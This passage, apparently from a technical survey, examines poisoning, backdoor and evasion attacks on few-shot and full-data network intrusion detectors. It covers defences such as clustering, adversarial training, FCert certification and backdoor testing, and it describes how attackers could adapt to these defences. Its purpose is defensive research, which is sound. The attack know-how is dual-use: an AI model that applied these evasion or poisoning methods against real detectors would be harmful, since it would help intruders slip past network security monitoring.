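A large dataset gives the defender a better chance of finding a backdoor before training. Severi and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that relies on poisoned points lying close together because they share the trigger's values. It keeps only the most important features (four for network traffic) and groups similar points labelled benign. It treats the largest group as clean and trains a model on that group and the known attacks. It then adds the groups that the model classifies most easily, retrains, and repeats these steps until it has included 80% of the groups. It discards the rest.

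On CTU-13, this reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 6% at a poison share of 0.5%, and to almost zero at the other shares. In the malware tests, the rate fell to between 6% and 21%. The defence also discards unusual benign traffic, and F1 on CTU-13 was between 0.86 and 0.97 afterwards. It needs many examples, though none have to be verified as clean. One experiment produced about 700 groups, while five benign support flows are too few to form a meaningful majority group with smaller ones around it.

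An attacker who knows about the defence could build the trigger partly from less important features so that the poisoned points no longer group together, though Severi and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack. Other methods of finding poisoned samples have already failed. *PCAP-Backdoor* reports that grouping samples by the detector's internal activity didn't separate those with triggers from benign ones. Xin and colleagues tried a method that looks for examples a model learns suspiciously quickly. It found none of the 320 poisoned files on MalConv and only eight on MalConvGCG, where the repair that followed removed the backdoor but left the detector with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

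## Altered traffic at test time: few-shot and full-data detectors compared

An attacker who can't reach a detector's labelled examples can still try evasion, which means changing the attack itself until the detector misclassifies it.

In the worked calculation, the prototypes were at 0 and 10 and the boundary was at 5, so a flow at 7 could evade the detector only if the attacker moved its embedding by more than 2. For a query with embedding $z$, nearest prototype $c_1$ and any other prototype $c_2$, the distance to the boundary between the two is

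$$m = \frac{\lVert z-c_2\rVert^2-\lVert z-c_1\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert}$$

Suppose the changes available to the attacker can move the embedding by at most $r$. If $m$ is larger than $r$ for every other prototype, evasion is impossible. For a given query and a frozen encoder, the support set affects only $m$, because $r$ depends only on the encoder.

A small support set makes $m$ less predictable. If the flows in each class vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 2, the boundary between two five-flow prototypes has a standard deviation of about 0.63. With 5,000 flows per class, it is 0.02. A company with five flows per class could easily end up with a boundary at 4.4 or 5.6, which leaves the flow at 7 a margin of 2.6 or 1.4. These shifts average to zero, so in this simple case having few examples doesn't reduce the average margin, but it does leave some companies with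 a weak boundary by chance. A trained final layer is less constrained than an average. Many different boundaries can fit 25 flows, and some pass close to ordinary members of a class.

The usual protection is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered examples:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big]$$

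For each example $x$ with label $y$, the procedure searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$ within the limit $\epsilon$, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, point out that this works much less well with little data. A detector trained on altered copies of five flows learns about those five flows and little about the rest of the class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, still describe training on only a few altered examples as a major challenge.

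### Where robustness came from in image classifiers

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) ran a white-box attack on few-shot image classifiers, changing each pixel of a query by up to about 3% of its range. Accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell from between 70% and 78% to zero for prototypical networks, MetaOptNet and a third method. MetaOptNet's wide margin between classes didn't help when small changes to an image could move its embedding a long way.

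Adversarial training on the support set didn't solve the problem either. With altered versions of its five examples per class, MAML's accuracy on altered queries rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while its accuracy on clean queries dropped from 60% to 32%.

Their own method, adversarial querying, trains on altered images at an earlier stage. In each practice task, the model adapts to a clean support set. The procedure then alters the query images to make the adapted model fail, and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce those failures. When a new task arrives, the model adapts to its clean examples as usual. Also altering the support images during practice brought no improvement.

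Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, used ordinary adversarial training instead of practice tasks. They trained an encoder on 64 classes of photographs with 600 images each, then froze it. To learn a new class, they averaged each example's embedding with the centres of the two most similar old classes, then averaged the results into a prototype.

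The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with five classes and five examples per class. "Robust encoder" means adversarial training on the old classes without practice tasks:

| Study | Classifier | Training | Clean queries | Altered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Prototypical network | Ordinary | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Prototypical network | Robust encoder | 31.1% | 22.3% |
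| Goldblum and colleagues | Prototypical network | Adversarial querying | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2 (linear classifier) | Robust encoder | 39.1% | 25.3% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2 (linear classifier) | Adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18 encoder | Adversarial querying | 59.3% | 32.2% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18, linear classifier | Robust encoder | 61.4% | 30.6% |
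| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18, adjusted prototypes | Robust encoder | 61.3% | 33.4% |

The studies reached different conclusions about whether practice tasks are necessary. Goldblum and colleagues found a robust encoder clearly worse than adversarial querying, while Subramanya and Pirsiavash found it about as good or better. Two additions in the later study explain part of the difference. Averaging the encoder's parameters during training raised the linear classifier's accuracy on altered queries from 28.0% to 30.6%, and the adjusted prototypes added almost three points more. The gap between the methods was much larger with DenseNet-161, a larger encoder. The robust encoder reached 33.9%, compared with 16.7% for adversarial querying, which was hard to scale up.

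In both studies, the classifier learned to resist alterations by training on old classes with plenty of data, and this resistance carried over to new classes. After adversarial training, the encoder gave an image and its altered copies similar embeddings, which makes $r$ smaller. A support set of clean examples is then enough to place the prototypes. Subramanya and Pirsiavash also trained a linear classifier on altered versions of a single example per class, but its accuracy on altered queries only changed from 19.6% to about 19%, a difference within the margin of error.

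The protection was still weak, since even the best classifier in the table misclassified two-thirds of the altered images. It also weakened when Subramanya and Pirsiavash enlarged the support set with artificial embeddings and trained a classifier on them. Accuracy on altered queries was then only 19.5%, although accuracy on clean ones stayed at 59.8%. They suspect that the classifier overfitted to clean data. The intrusion detector of Zhao and colleagues, which replaces mislabelled flows with artificial embeddings, might have the same weakness, but they didn't test it against evasion.

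Adjusting prototypes is also risky when classifying traffic. If benign traffic is one of the old classes and a new attack resembles it, the adjustment would pull the attack's prototype towards benign traffic.

Nayak and colleagues used no altered examples in training. Instead, they trained the encoder to rely on the coarse structure of an image, because attacks mostly disturb its fine detail. With one example per class on CIFAR-FS, another image collection, accuracy on altered queries was 28 points higher than with adversarial querying, and training took about a fifth of the time. Their method also adapts to the unlabelled queries, which may account for part of the gain. The method would be difficult to apply to flow records, because their columns have no natural order and therefore no such coarse structure.

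Few-shot detectors outside image classification have made less use of these ideas. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) is an exception. It describes a detector of machine-generated text that trains against an attacker model, with both improving in turn. In its 32-shot test, the detector was 99.5% accurate, compared with 86.1% for a pretrained language model with ordinary fine-tuning. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) uses prototypes to learn new malware families from a few examples, but it aims to keep up with changes in malware over time, not to resist an attacker who tailors a file to a particular detector.

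### Which features an attacker can change

The pixel limit used in the image tests doesn't apply to network traffic. Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) reports that one research team makes a similar argument about malware, concluding that defences designed for small changes fail there. Network attackers, however, can change only some features.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) divides flow features into three groups by how much control an attacker has over them. Attackers directly control what their own machine sends, such as its packet count. They can influence statistics over many connections, such as connection rates, only by changing their behaviour for a while. They have no control over the victim's replies or delays in the network. Li's attack changed only the directly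 controllable features, which made up 30% to 56% of all features, depending on the dataset.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, counts 42 of 82 features as controllable. Zaro lets the attacker change the time between packets but not the TCP flags, which mark stages of a connection, whereas Li holds the time between packets fixed and allows changes to flags that the sender sets. The two studies therefore report success rates for different kinds of attacker, even where both use traffic from the same family of datasets.

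### Language models as traffic classifiers

Li tested seven open language models with between 3.8 and 32 billion parameters on five public datasets. A program converted each flow to text, and the model classified it. The results show how a text-based detector reacts to altered traffic, but this wasn't a few-shot test, because the prompts contained no labelled examples and the fine-tuned versions learned from a dataset's whole training split.

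The attacker had labelled data from the same dataset but couldn't query the target. Li computed the changes on XGBoost as a substitute and applied the same altered flows to the language models, to LightGBM (another method based on decision trees) and to a small neural network. The table gives the share of correctly classified flows that each got wrong after the change, averaged over limits from 1% to 50% of a feature's range:

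| Dataset | Controllable features | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

Language models were much more vulnerable than LightGBM on RT-IoT2022, less vulnerable on HIKARI-2021, and about the same on the two oldest datasets. Li attributes the neural network's low figures to the substitute, since changes computed on decision trees carried over poorly to the network. The figures therefore don't show that the network is robust.

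The success rates include benign flows that became false alarms. For attacks alone, the language models' average error rate was between 39% and 78%. Even that overstates how many attacks would go undetected, because it counts attacks that the model assigned to a different attack class and answers that matched no class.

Many of the errors also had little to do with how the attacker calculated the changes. On RT-IoT2022, the attack's success rate was already 47% when features could change by only 1% of their range, and raising that limit to 50% increased the success rate only to 58%. In a separate test on the same dataset, random changes caused LLaMA3-8B to misclassify 45% of flows, compared with 61% for calculated changes of the same size.

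Some of the altered records couldn't have come from real traffic. Li didn't require packet counts to be whole numbers, related features to agree or the attack to keep working. On NSL-KDD, rounding the counts made no difference for the smallest changes but reduced the success rate by 22% to 26% for larger ones.

One defence Li tested worked much better for LightGBM than for language models, and another was tested only on LightGBM. Rounding the controllable features to coarse steps reduced the attack's success against LightGBM by about 60% on RT-IoT2022, but by only 7% to 13% against a language model. On HIKARI-2021, rounding made a language model slightly more vulnerable to small changes. These results matter for few-shot prompts like those of Rehman and colleagues, which already contain rounded values. Adversarial training of LightGBM, with altered flows making up a quarter of the training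 data, reduced the attack's success by at least 97% on both datasets without lowering F1. Li didn't test this defence against an attacker who knew about the retraining.

### Full-data detectors and unseen attacks

Conventional detectors did far better in Zaro's tests. Zaro trained four of them on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, using 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each of six attack families. The detectors only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. When alterations could at most roughly double a typical feature, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of altered attacks, even under the most damaging of several methods. One method queried the detector for its scores, which an outsider normally can't see.

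LightGBM's failures in Li's study are compatible with XGBoost's near-perfect score in Zaro's, because measured robustness depends heavily on the rules of the test, and the two studies used different rules. Li counted false alarms and confusion between attack classes as successes for the attacker. The limits on changes to the traffic also differed, because Li measured changes against a feature's whole range. Five percent of a byte count's range can be several thousand bytes, enough to make a small flow many times larger.

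Zaro's split put flows from the same attack session in both the training and the test data, which makes detection easier. When the test flows came from later in each recording, one of the neural networks caught 80.3% of altered attacks instead of 90.9%. The two tree-based detectors stayed above 98%.

The same detectors missed many attacks of kinds they hadn't been trained on. When Zaro retrained them with one attack family left out, the random forest caught an average of 76% of that family's unaltered flows, XGBoost caught 40%, and the two neural networks caught 26% and 23%. A full-data detector can therefore withstand changes to familiar attacks and still miss most of the flows from a new one.

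### Whether real attackers could do this

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, whose first version dates from 2023, argue that most of this research describes attackers who don't exist. An outsider can't edit a flow record inside the detector, only send different packets. To do that deliberately, the attacker has to know which features the detector uses and how it processes them, then find packets that produce the desired values. The packets must also remain valid and still carry out the attack, which researchers seldom check. Finally, a detector reports to the defenders, so the attacker gets no answer to learn from.

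They accept three approaches as partly practical, each with a serious drawback:

- An infected machine can add between 1 and 100 random bytes to its packets without knowing anything about the detector. This is easy, but it can make the traffic more conspicuous.
- An attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and dropped packets. These signs also depend on network load and hardware, and collecting them takes long enough for someone to notice.
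- An attacker can train a substitute on captured traffic and adjust the duration, packet count and byte count of botnet connections. The study that proposed this assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

Li's attack works without querying the target, so one of these objections doesn't apply to it. The others still apply, because the attacker knows the features and edits records instead of packets.

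elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that regular retraining makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date. They retrained three detectors daily on traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked each with changes computed on that day's model, then on a model one or two days old. The table gives accuracy under an attack that adjusts the features in repeated small steps:

| Detector | No attack | Current model | One day old | Two days old |
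|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Retraining clearly weakened the attack. But the neural network, which had caught all attacks before, still missed 10% when the changes were a day old and 14% when they were two days old. Those rates might be high enough for an intruder who can try several times. The test covered only three days and gave the attacker direct access to the features.

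Some of these objections are weaker for few-shot detectors. A frozen encoder stays the same when the detector learns a new attack, so an attacker's knowledge of it doesn't go out of date. The assumption that an attacker has half of the training data is also less far-fetched for a new botnet, because its operator produced all the flows from which the analysts chose their five examples. The attacker would still have to guess the benign examples and turn the calculated changes into working traffic. These are inferences from how the detectors work, since elShehaby and Matrawy didn't examine few-shot learning.

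### The missing experiment

No published test appears to compare few-shot and full-data detectors on the same traffic under the same evasion attack. Li's prompts contained no examples, and Zaro leaves detectors based on meta-learning to later work. The image studies show that few-shot classifiers without special training are easy to evade, but so are ordinary image classifiers. These studies therefore don't isolate the effect of having few examples.

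Zaro's setup could serve as a starting point. Researchers would hold out one attack family, such as password guessing, for which the corrected dataset has 4,853 training flows. They would train an encoder on benign traffic and the other families, freeze it, and then add the held-out family with 5, 50, 500 or all 4,853 labelled flows. Only the number of examples would change. Three further detectors would put the results in context:

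| Detector | Flows from the new family | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with prototypes | 5 to 4,853 | The effect of the number of examples |
| The same, with an adversarially trained encoder | 5 to 4,853 | Whether robustness carries over from old attacks |
| XGBoost | 4,853 | The loss compared with a detector trained on full data |
| XGBoost | None | What the company would have on the first day of the attack |

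Every detector should be set to the same false-alarm rate. Because results can depend on which five flows are drawn, researchers should repeat the few-shot tests with many random draws and report the worst results as well as the average. The training flows should come from earlier sessions than the test flows.

A fair attack is harder to arrange, because changes computed on a single substitute model favour whichever detector differs most from it, as happened with Li's neural network. The researchers would need several substitutes, plus a white-box attack on each detector under the same limits. They would also have to send some of the altered traffic over a real network to confirm that the attack still works and that the detector extracts the intended features.

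Both the detection rate under attack and the drop from the clean rate would matter. Suppose evasion reduced the detection rate of a five-flow detector from 80% to 55% and that of a full-data detector from 99% to 95%. The few-shot detector would be less robust. But if an XGBoost detector not trained on the attack family caught 40%, as Zaro's did on average, the few-shot detector would catch more on the first day of a new attack. If the detection rate with the frozen encoder fell about as much with 4,853 labelled flows as with five, the weakness would lie in the encoder, and labelling more traffic would do little to prevent evasion.

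## Checking a small labelled set and certifying its limits

At ten minutes per flow, an analyst could check all 25 flows in the company's support set in a little over four hours. The same check on 5,000 flows for each of the five classes would take more than 4,000 hours. For each flow, the analyst can find out which sensor recorded it and when, which machines were involved, who chose the label and, if the company kept the packets, what the connection did. This can expose relabelled records, copies of the same flow, and examples that all came from one machine.

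Checking the labelled set is much less useful against poisoned examples with correct labels. Wang and colleagues, who developed the FCert defence, found it very hard to tell by eye whether someone had tampered with a correctly labelled image. An unusual botnet flow is still correctly labelled as botnet traffic, and its record doesn't show whether the operator made it unusual on purpose.

### Too few examples to compare

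A common automatic check flags any example more than three standard deviations from the mean of its class. In a class of $K$ examples, however, no example can be further than $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also shifts the mean and enlarges the standard deviation. For five examples the limit is 1.79, and the check can't flag anything in a class of fewer than eleven.

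In the worked calculation, the attack flows at 10, 10, 10, 10 and 35 have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so the flow at 35 is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. It would still be 1.79 standard deviations away if its value were 3,500. With 99 other flows at 10 instead of four, it would be 9.9 standard deviations away.

Measuring the distance from the median would pick out the 35, but real flows vary. If the five values were 6, 9, 10, 14 and 35, the 35 could be poison or a rarer form of the attack. The analyst would need more flows to tell which, and discarding the 35 might remove the only example of the rarer form.

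### What twenty test flows can show

Suppose the analysts set aside 20 further attack flows to test the detector. If poisoning lowers its detection rate from 95% to 85%, the expected result falls from 19 catches to 17. Chance alone can produce a difference of two:

| Flows caught out of 20 | Chance if the true rate is 95% | Chance if the true rate is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 4% |
| 19 | 38% | 14% |
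| 18 | 19% | 23% |
| 17 or fewer | 8% | 60% |

The damaged detector would catch at least 18 flows about 40% of the time, which would probably satisfy the analysts. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 140 attack flows for the test before the change and another 140 for the test after it, and a company with that many flows from a new attack would have little need for few-shot learning.

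False-alarm rates are easier to test because benign traffic is plentiful, but a small sample leaves the rate just as uncertain. If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 benign flows, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

The source of the test flows matters as well as their number. If a botnet operator shaped the five support flows and the 20 test flows in the same way, the detector could catch all 20 and still miss the botnet's later traffic. The analysts should therefore take test flows from a later date or a different victim, though such flows are even scarcer.

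### How FCert classifies a query

FCert accepts that some examples may be bad and limits what they can do. It doesn't build a prototype. It measures the distance from the query to every support example, sorts the $K$ distances within each class as $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_K$, discards the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$R = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i$$

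Wang and colleagues call $R$ the robust distance and assign the query to the class with the smallest $R$. With five examples and $K' = 2$, only the middle distance remains, so the rule resembles the median in the worked calculation.

The trimming makes it possible to calculate the worst that an attacker could do. Suppose the attacker can replace $T$ examples of a class, with $T$ no larger than $K'$. To make the class look as far away as possible, the attacker replaces the $T$ closest examples with very distant ones. FCert discards the new extremes, but the average now covers distances that are each $T$ places further along the original order:

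$$\overline{R}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i$$

To make a class look as close as possible, the attacker does the reverse, which moves the average $T$ places towards the smaller distances and gives a lower bound, $\underline{R}(T)$. If the upper bound for the predicted class is below the lower bound for every other class, replacing $T$ examples in each class can't change the prediction. Wang and colleagues call the largest such $T$ the certified poisoning size. They also prove that no larger size can be certified without further assumptions, because an attacker with one more example per class can reach the bounds.

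### One query by hand

Take a query whose distances to five attack examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and whose distances to five benign examples are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With $K' = 2$, the robust distances are 3 and 7, so FCert classifies the query as an attack. The table gives the worst case for different numbers of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned examples | Attack class, at its furthest | Benign class, at its closest | Verdict |
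|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | Attack |
| One in each class | 4 | 6 | Attack, guaranteed |
| Two in the attack class | 5 | 7 | Attack, guaranteed |
| Two in the benign class | 3 | 4 | Attack, guaranteed |
| Two in each class | 5 | 4 | Not guaranteed |

FCert can therefore certify this query against any two poisoned examples in total, but not against two in each class. The attacker may change the chosen examples in any way, including their labels, and may know the encoder, the support set and FCert itself. Even replacing two attack examples with flows at a distance of 1,000 would raise the robust distance only to 5.

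A defender never knows which examples are clean, but can make the same calculation with the support set they have. If the calculation certifies a verdict for $T$ poisoned examples, replacing up to $T$ examples in the set with clean ones would not change the verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, because a detector can misclassify a query even with a clean support set.

### How many poisoned examples FCert tolerates

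FCert needs at least one distance left after trimming, so $K'$ can be at most $(K-1)/2$, rounded down. This limits the number of poisoned examples that it can tolerate:

| Examples per class | Most poisoned examples per class | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 20 | 9 | 45% |

With one example per class, no certificate is possible. Two examples don't help, because if they disagree, there is no majority to show which is sound. Adding a third therefore helps a defender more than adding most later examples.

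The table gives upper limits, and many queries fall short of them because their distances to different classes are too similar. Certified accuracy is the share of queries that FCert both classifies correctly and certifies against $T$ poisoned examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* reports that FCert's certified accuracy on images was 70% against three poisoned examples on tieredImageNet and 37% against four on CIFAR-FS. With ten examples per class and no poison, FCert was 88% accurate on CIFAR-FS.

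These results come from small tests. That study's default test had ten tasks with one query per class, so a five-class result comes from 50 queries. Wang and colleagues used 100 queries for their five-class tests.

Certified accuracy is a minimum over all possible attacks, so accuracy under a particular attack can be higher. Wang and colleagues attacked FCert on a task with 15 species of bird and 15 images of each, with FCert discarding the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98% without poison, 97% with two poisoned images per class, 94% with four, 54% with six and zero with eight. The trimming limited the damage from up to five poisoned images per class, and at eight the poisoned images were the majority.

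The FCert defence took only slightly longer per query than a prototypical network (0.36 milliseconds against 0.34), and the two were similarly accurate when there was no attack.

LeFCert, the method in *Provably Robust Adaptation*, gets better figures by also comparing each query with the embedding of the class's name, which the attacker didn't supply. It uses encoders that handle both images and text. Its certified accuracy on tieredImageNet was 92% against three poisoned examples. Most traffic encoders don't embed text in this way, so LeFCert has no direct equivalent for flows.

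FCert certifies each query separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for each. This is pessimistic, because a real attacker has to use the same set against all of them. A version of LeFCert called LeFCert-C accounts for this by finding the division of poisoned examples among the classes that leaves the most queries without a guarantee. With four poisoned examples, it certified 94% of queries on CIFAR-FS, compared with 37% for FCert. LeFCert-C's guarantee is useful to a defender who wants to limit general damage. FCert's separate calculation is more relevant against an intruder who only needs one flow to get through, because that intruder will choose the poison for that flow.

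### What the certificate leaves out

Like the median, FCert doesn't protect against a botnet operator who supplies all five examples, because trimming the extremes would leave only misleading examples. Wang and colleagues concede that attackers can't always poison a small set from a trusted source, but the examples of a new network attack don't come from a trusted source.

The certificate also assumes that the encoder hasn't been tampered with. Wang and colleagues used encoders from OpenAI and Meta that they assumed were trustworthy, and left tampered encoders to future work. The certificate doesn't cover evasion or backdoors either, because both involve changing the query. If a trigger moves a query's embedding next to the benign examples, FCert gives the wrong answer even though all the distances are correct.

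Those encoders had also learned from at least 142 million images, and they separated the classes well. Traffic classes can overlap badly, as benign packets and ARP spoofing did in Revell and colleagues' tests. When classes overlap, a query's distances to them are similar, so FCert would certify fewer queries. No published study appears to have measured how many it certifies on network traffic.

### Testing a model for a backdoor

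A defender who can't trust the encoder has to test it for backdoors separately. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tried one such test on a neural network trained on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They used two timing features as the trigger and altered 0.005% of the training records. The trigger worked every time on botnet traffic and distributed floods, while accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

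One proposed check compares the suspect model with a second one of the same design, trained to imitate normal behaviour on a small set of trusted data. A program changes one feature at a time and records, for each model, how large a change makes attacks pass as benign and how often it works. The features on which the models differ most are the likely triggers.

The comparison was necessary because clean detectors are also sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of reply packets, 20 other features needed a smaller change to fool the poisoned model, but the reply rate ranked first after the comparison. When flow duration was the trigger, it scored 1.07 and the next feature scored 0.67. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned the total time between reply packets, that feature came second with 0.889, behind an unpoisoned feature with 0.914, although they describe the separation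 as clear in every case.

They then removed the neurons that responded most to the trigger and fine-tuned the network on clean data. In tests with password-guessing traffic, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning rates. At the fifth, the success rate fell only from 100% to 26%.

*PBP* reports a similar repair for malware classifiers that reverses the training updates for suspicious neurons during fine-tuning. The repair cut the attack's success rate from 100% to almost zero using clean data equal to 1% of the training set, which would be 600 programs for a detector trained on 60,000. A company with 25 labelled flows doesn't have that much data for its attack classes, though it may have enough benign traffic for part of the repair.

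### Checking whether the examples agree

Another way to check a support set is to test whether the detector can classify each example using the others. An analyst could leave out one of the five botnet flows, give the detector the other four and see whether it classifies the fifth as botnet traffic. Tan, Chong and colleagues show in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) and their extended study of 2021 that a misclassification in this test can be a misleading warning sign.

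The attack described earlier alters all five images of a class, moving them close together in the embedding, so some of them can be used to classify the others very accurately. In the 2021 tests, this agreement was higher in poisoned sets than in clean sets in every case, so flagging sets with low agreement would have picked out the clean ones.

Tan and colleagues therefore add a filter $r$ that removes fine detail from the four remaining examples, $S$. They compare the classifier's scores $h$ for the fifth, $q$, before and after filtering:

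$$U = \lVert h(r(S),\, q) - h(S,\, q)\rVert_1$$

Filtering should make little difference for clean images, but it disturbs the small alterations the attack depends on. A large $U$ therefore suggests poisoning. The best filter was an autoencoder trained to reproduce both an image and its embedding.

The table gives the results with this filter for two attack methods. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned set gets a higher $U$ than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Cross-Attention Network is a classifier that gives more weight to the parts of two images that match:

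| Classifier and images | Agreement, clean set | Agreement, poisoned set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network, Mini-ImageNet | 69.7% | 73.6–81.5% | 0.979–0.999 |
| Relation Network, birds | 83.4% | 91.9–94.7% | 0.974–0.997 |
| Cross-Attention Network, Mini-ImageNet | 78.3% | 100% | 0.999 |
| Cross-Attention Network, birds | 87.6% | 98.7–99.9% | 0.988–0.999 |
| Prototypical network, Mini-ImageNet | 67.9% | 99.3–99.9% | 0.973–0.999 |
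| Prototypical network, birds | 84.3% | 98.1–99.8% | 0.942–0.999 |

Tan and colleagues report AUROC, but not the share of poisoned sets they would catch at a fixed rate of false alarms. They suggest setting the threshold on clean sets, for example to flag 5% of them. The check applies only to new support sets, so a company that added one class a week would get two or three false alarms a year. The same rate would produce far too many if the check applied to each of a million flows a day.

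When the attacker altered only one of the five images, the attack was less effective but also harder to detect, partly because the altered image might be the one left out, which the filter doesn't process. Averaging over all five ways of leaving one image out should improve detection.

Tan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could include the filter in the calculation and look for changes that mislead the classifier both before and after filtering. The attacker would have fewer changes to choose from, but Wang and colleagues point out that other defences without a guarantee have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

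The botnet operator wouldn't even need to do that. The filter detects small, fragile alterations, but the operator can send real connections with unusual durations or packet counts. Removing fine detail from those records would leave them just as unusual.

The simple version of the check can also wrongly reject clean sets when genuine attacks vary a lot. Clean images of one class matched one another only 68% to 88% of the time. If the five results for a set were independent, a rule that flagged any disagreement would reject about half of clean sets at the 88% rate and more than four in five at the 68% rate. Varied attacks such as service detection would probably often fail such a rule.

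The filters may not transfer to traffic either. Smoothing neighbouring pixels makes no sense for a list of flow features. Rounding is the easiest filter to apply to flow features, but on images its AUROC ranged from 0.057 to 0.999, depending on the classifier and the attack. An autoencoder trained on a company's unlabelled traffic would be more promising, but there appears to be no published test of one for this purpose.

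### Protecting each access point

Some ordinary precautions don't require the defender to recognise poisoned examples. Those suggested here are based on how the detectors work, and their effect on few-shot intrusion detectors has not yet been measured.

For the support set, the number of independent sources matters more than the number of flows. If all five flows come from one honeypot and an attacker recognises it, all five are bad. If they come from five organisations, each with a separate 10% chance of supplying a bad flow, the chance of at least one bad flow is 41%, but the chance of three or more, the number needed to defeat FCert, is less than 1%. Independent sources and trimming therefore work much better together than either does alone. This calculation does not hold if one operator behaves atypically towards all five organisations, so the analysts should also collect flows from different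 dates.

Waiting before adopting a new class gives them time to do this, but leaves the network exposed to the attack in the meantime. With a frozen encoder and prototypes, they may not have to wait. Adding an attack prototype can change a query's label only to the new attack class. A badly poisoned attack class can therefore raise false alarms or fail to catch the attack it was added for, but it can't make the detector call another attack benign. Changing the benign examples or replacing those of an existing attack can do that. The company could add new attack classes at once and reserve the delay and a second reviewer for those other changes. This doesn't apply to MAML or a retrained final layer, where any example can affect every class.

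Running a conventional detector alongside the few-shot one limits the harm from a poisoned support set or example store, and may also catch some altered queries. If an alarm from either detector counts, poisoning the few-shot detector can't hide anything the conventional one catches. The conventional detector may not catch much when the attack is unfamiliar, though, as Zaro's tests showed.

Both detectors also raise many false alarms when traffic is heavy. Apurba and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of about 8% for RAG-IDS, with or without poison. At that rate, a million benign flows a day would produce about 80,000 false alarms. A company that uses such a detector only to explain the conventional detector's alarms should not let it dismiss them.

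The example store needs a record of who added each entry and when. If a threat-intelligence feed turns out to be compromised, the company can delete everything that came from it. Without the record, it would have to check every entry or discard the whole store.

Rollback is easiest for prototypes on a frozen encoder. Once the analysts remove a bad flow, the detector only has to average the remaining embeddings again to erase the flow's influence. With MAML, they have to repeat the adaptation from the stored starting parameters. In a detector like that of Zhao and colleagues, where each version teaches the next, they have to go back to the last version before the bad flow and repeat every later update. The company therefore needs to keep old versions of the model as well as the examples. It should also keep its flow records for some time, so the repaired detector can search them for intrusions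 the poisoned one missed.
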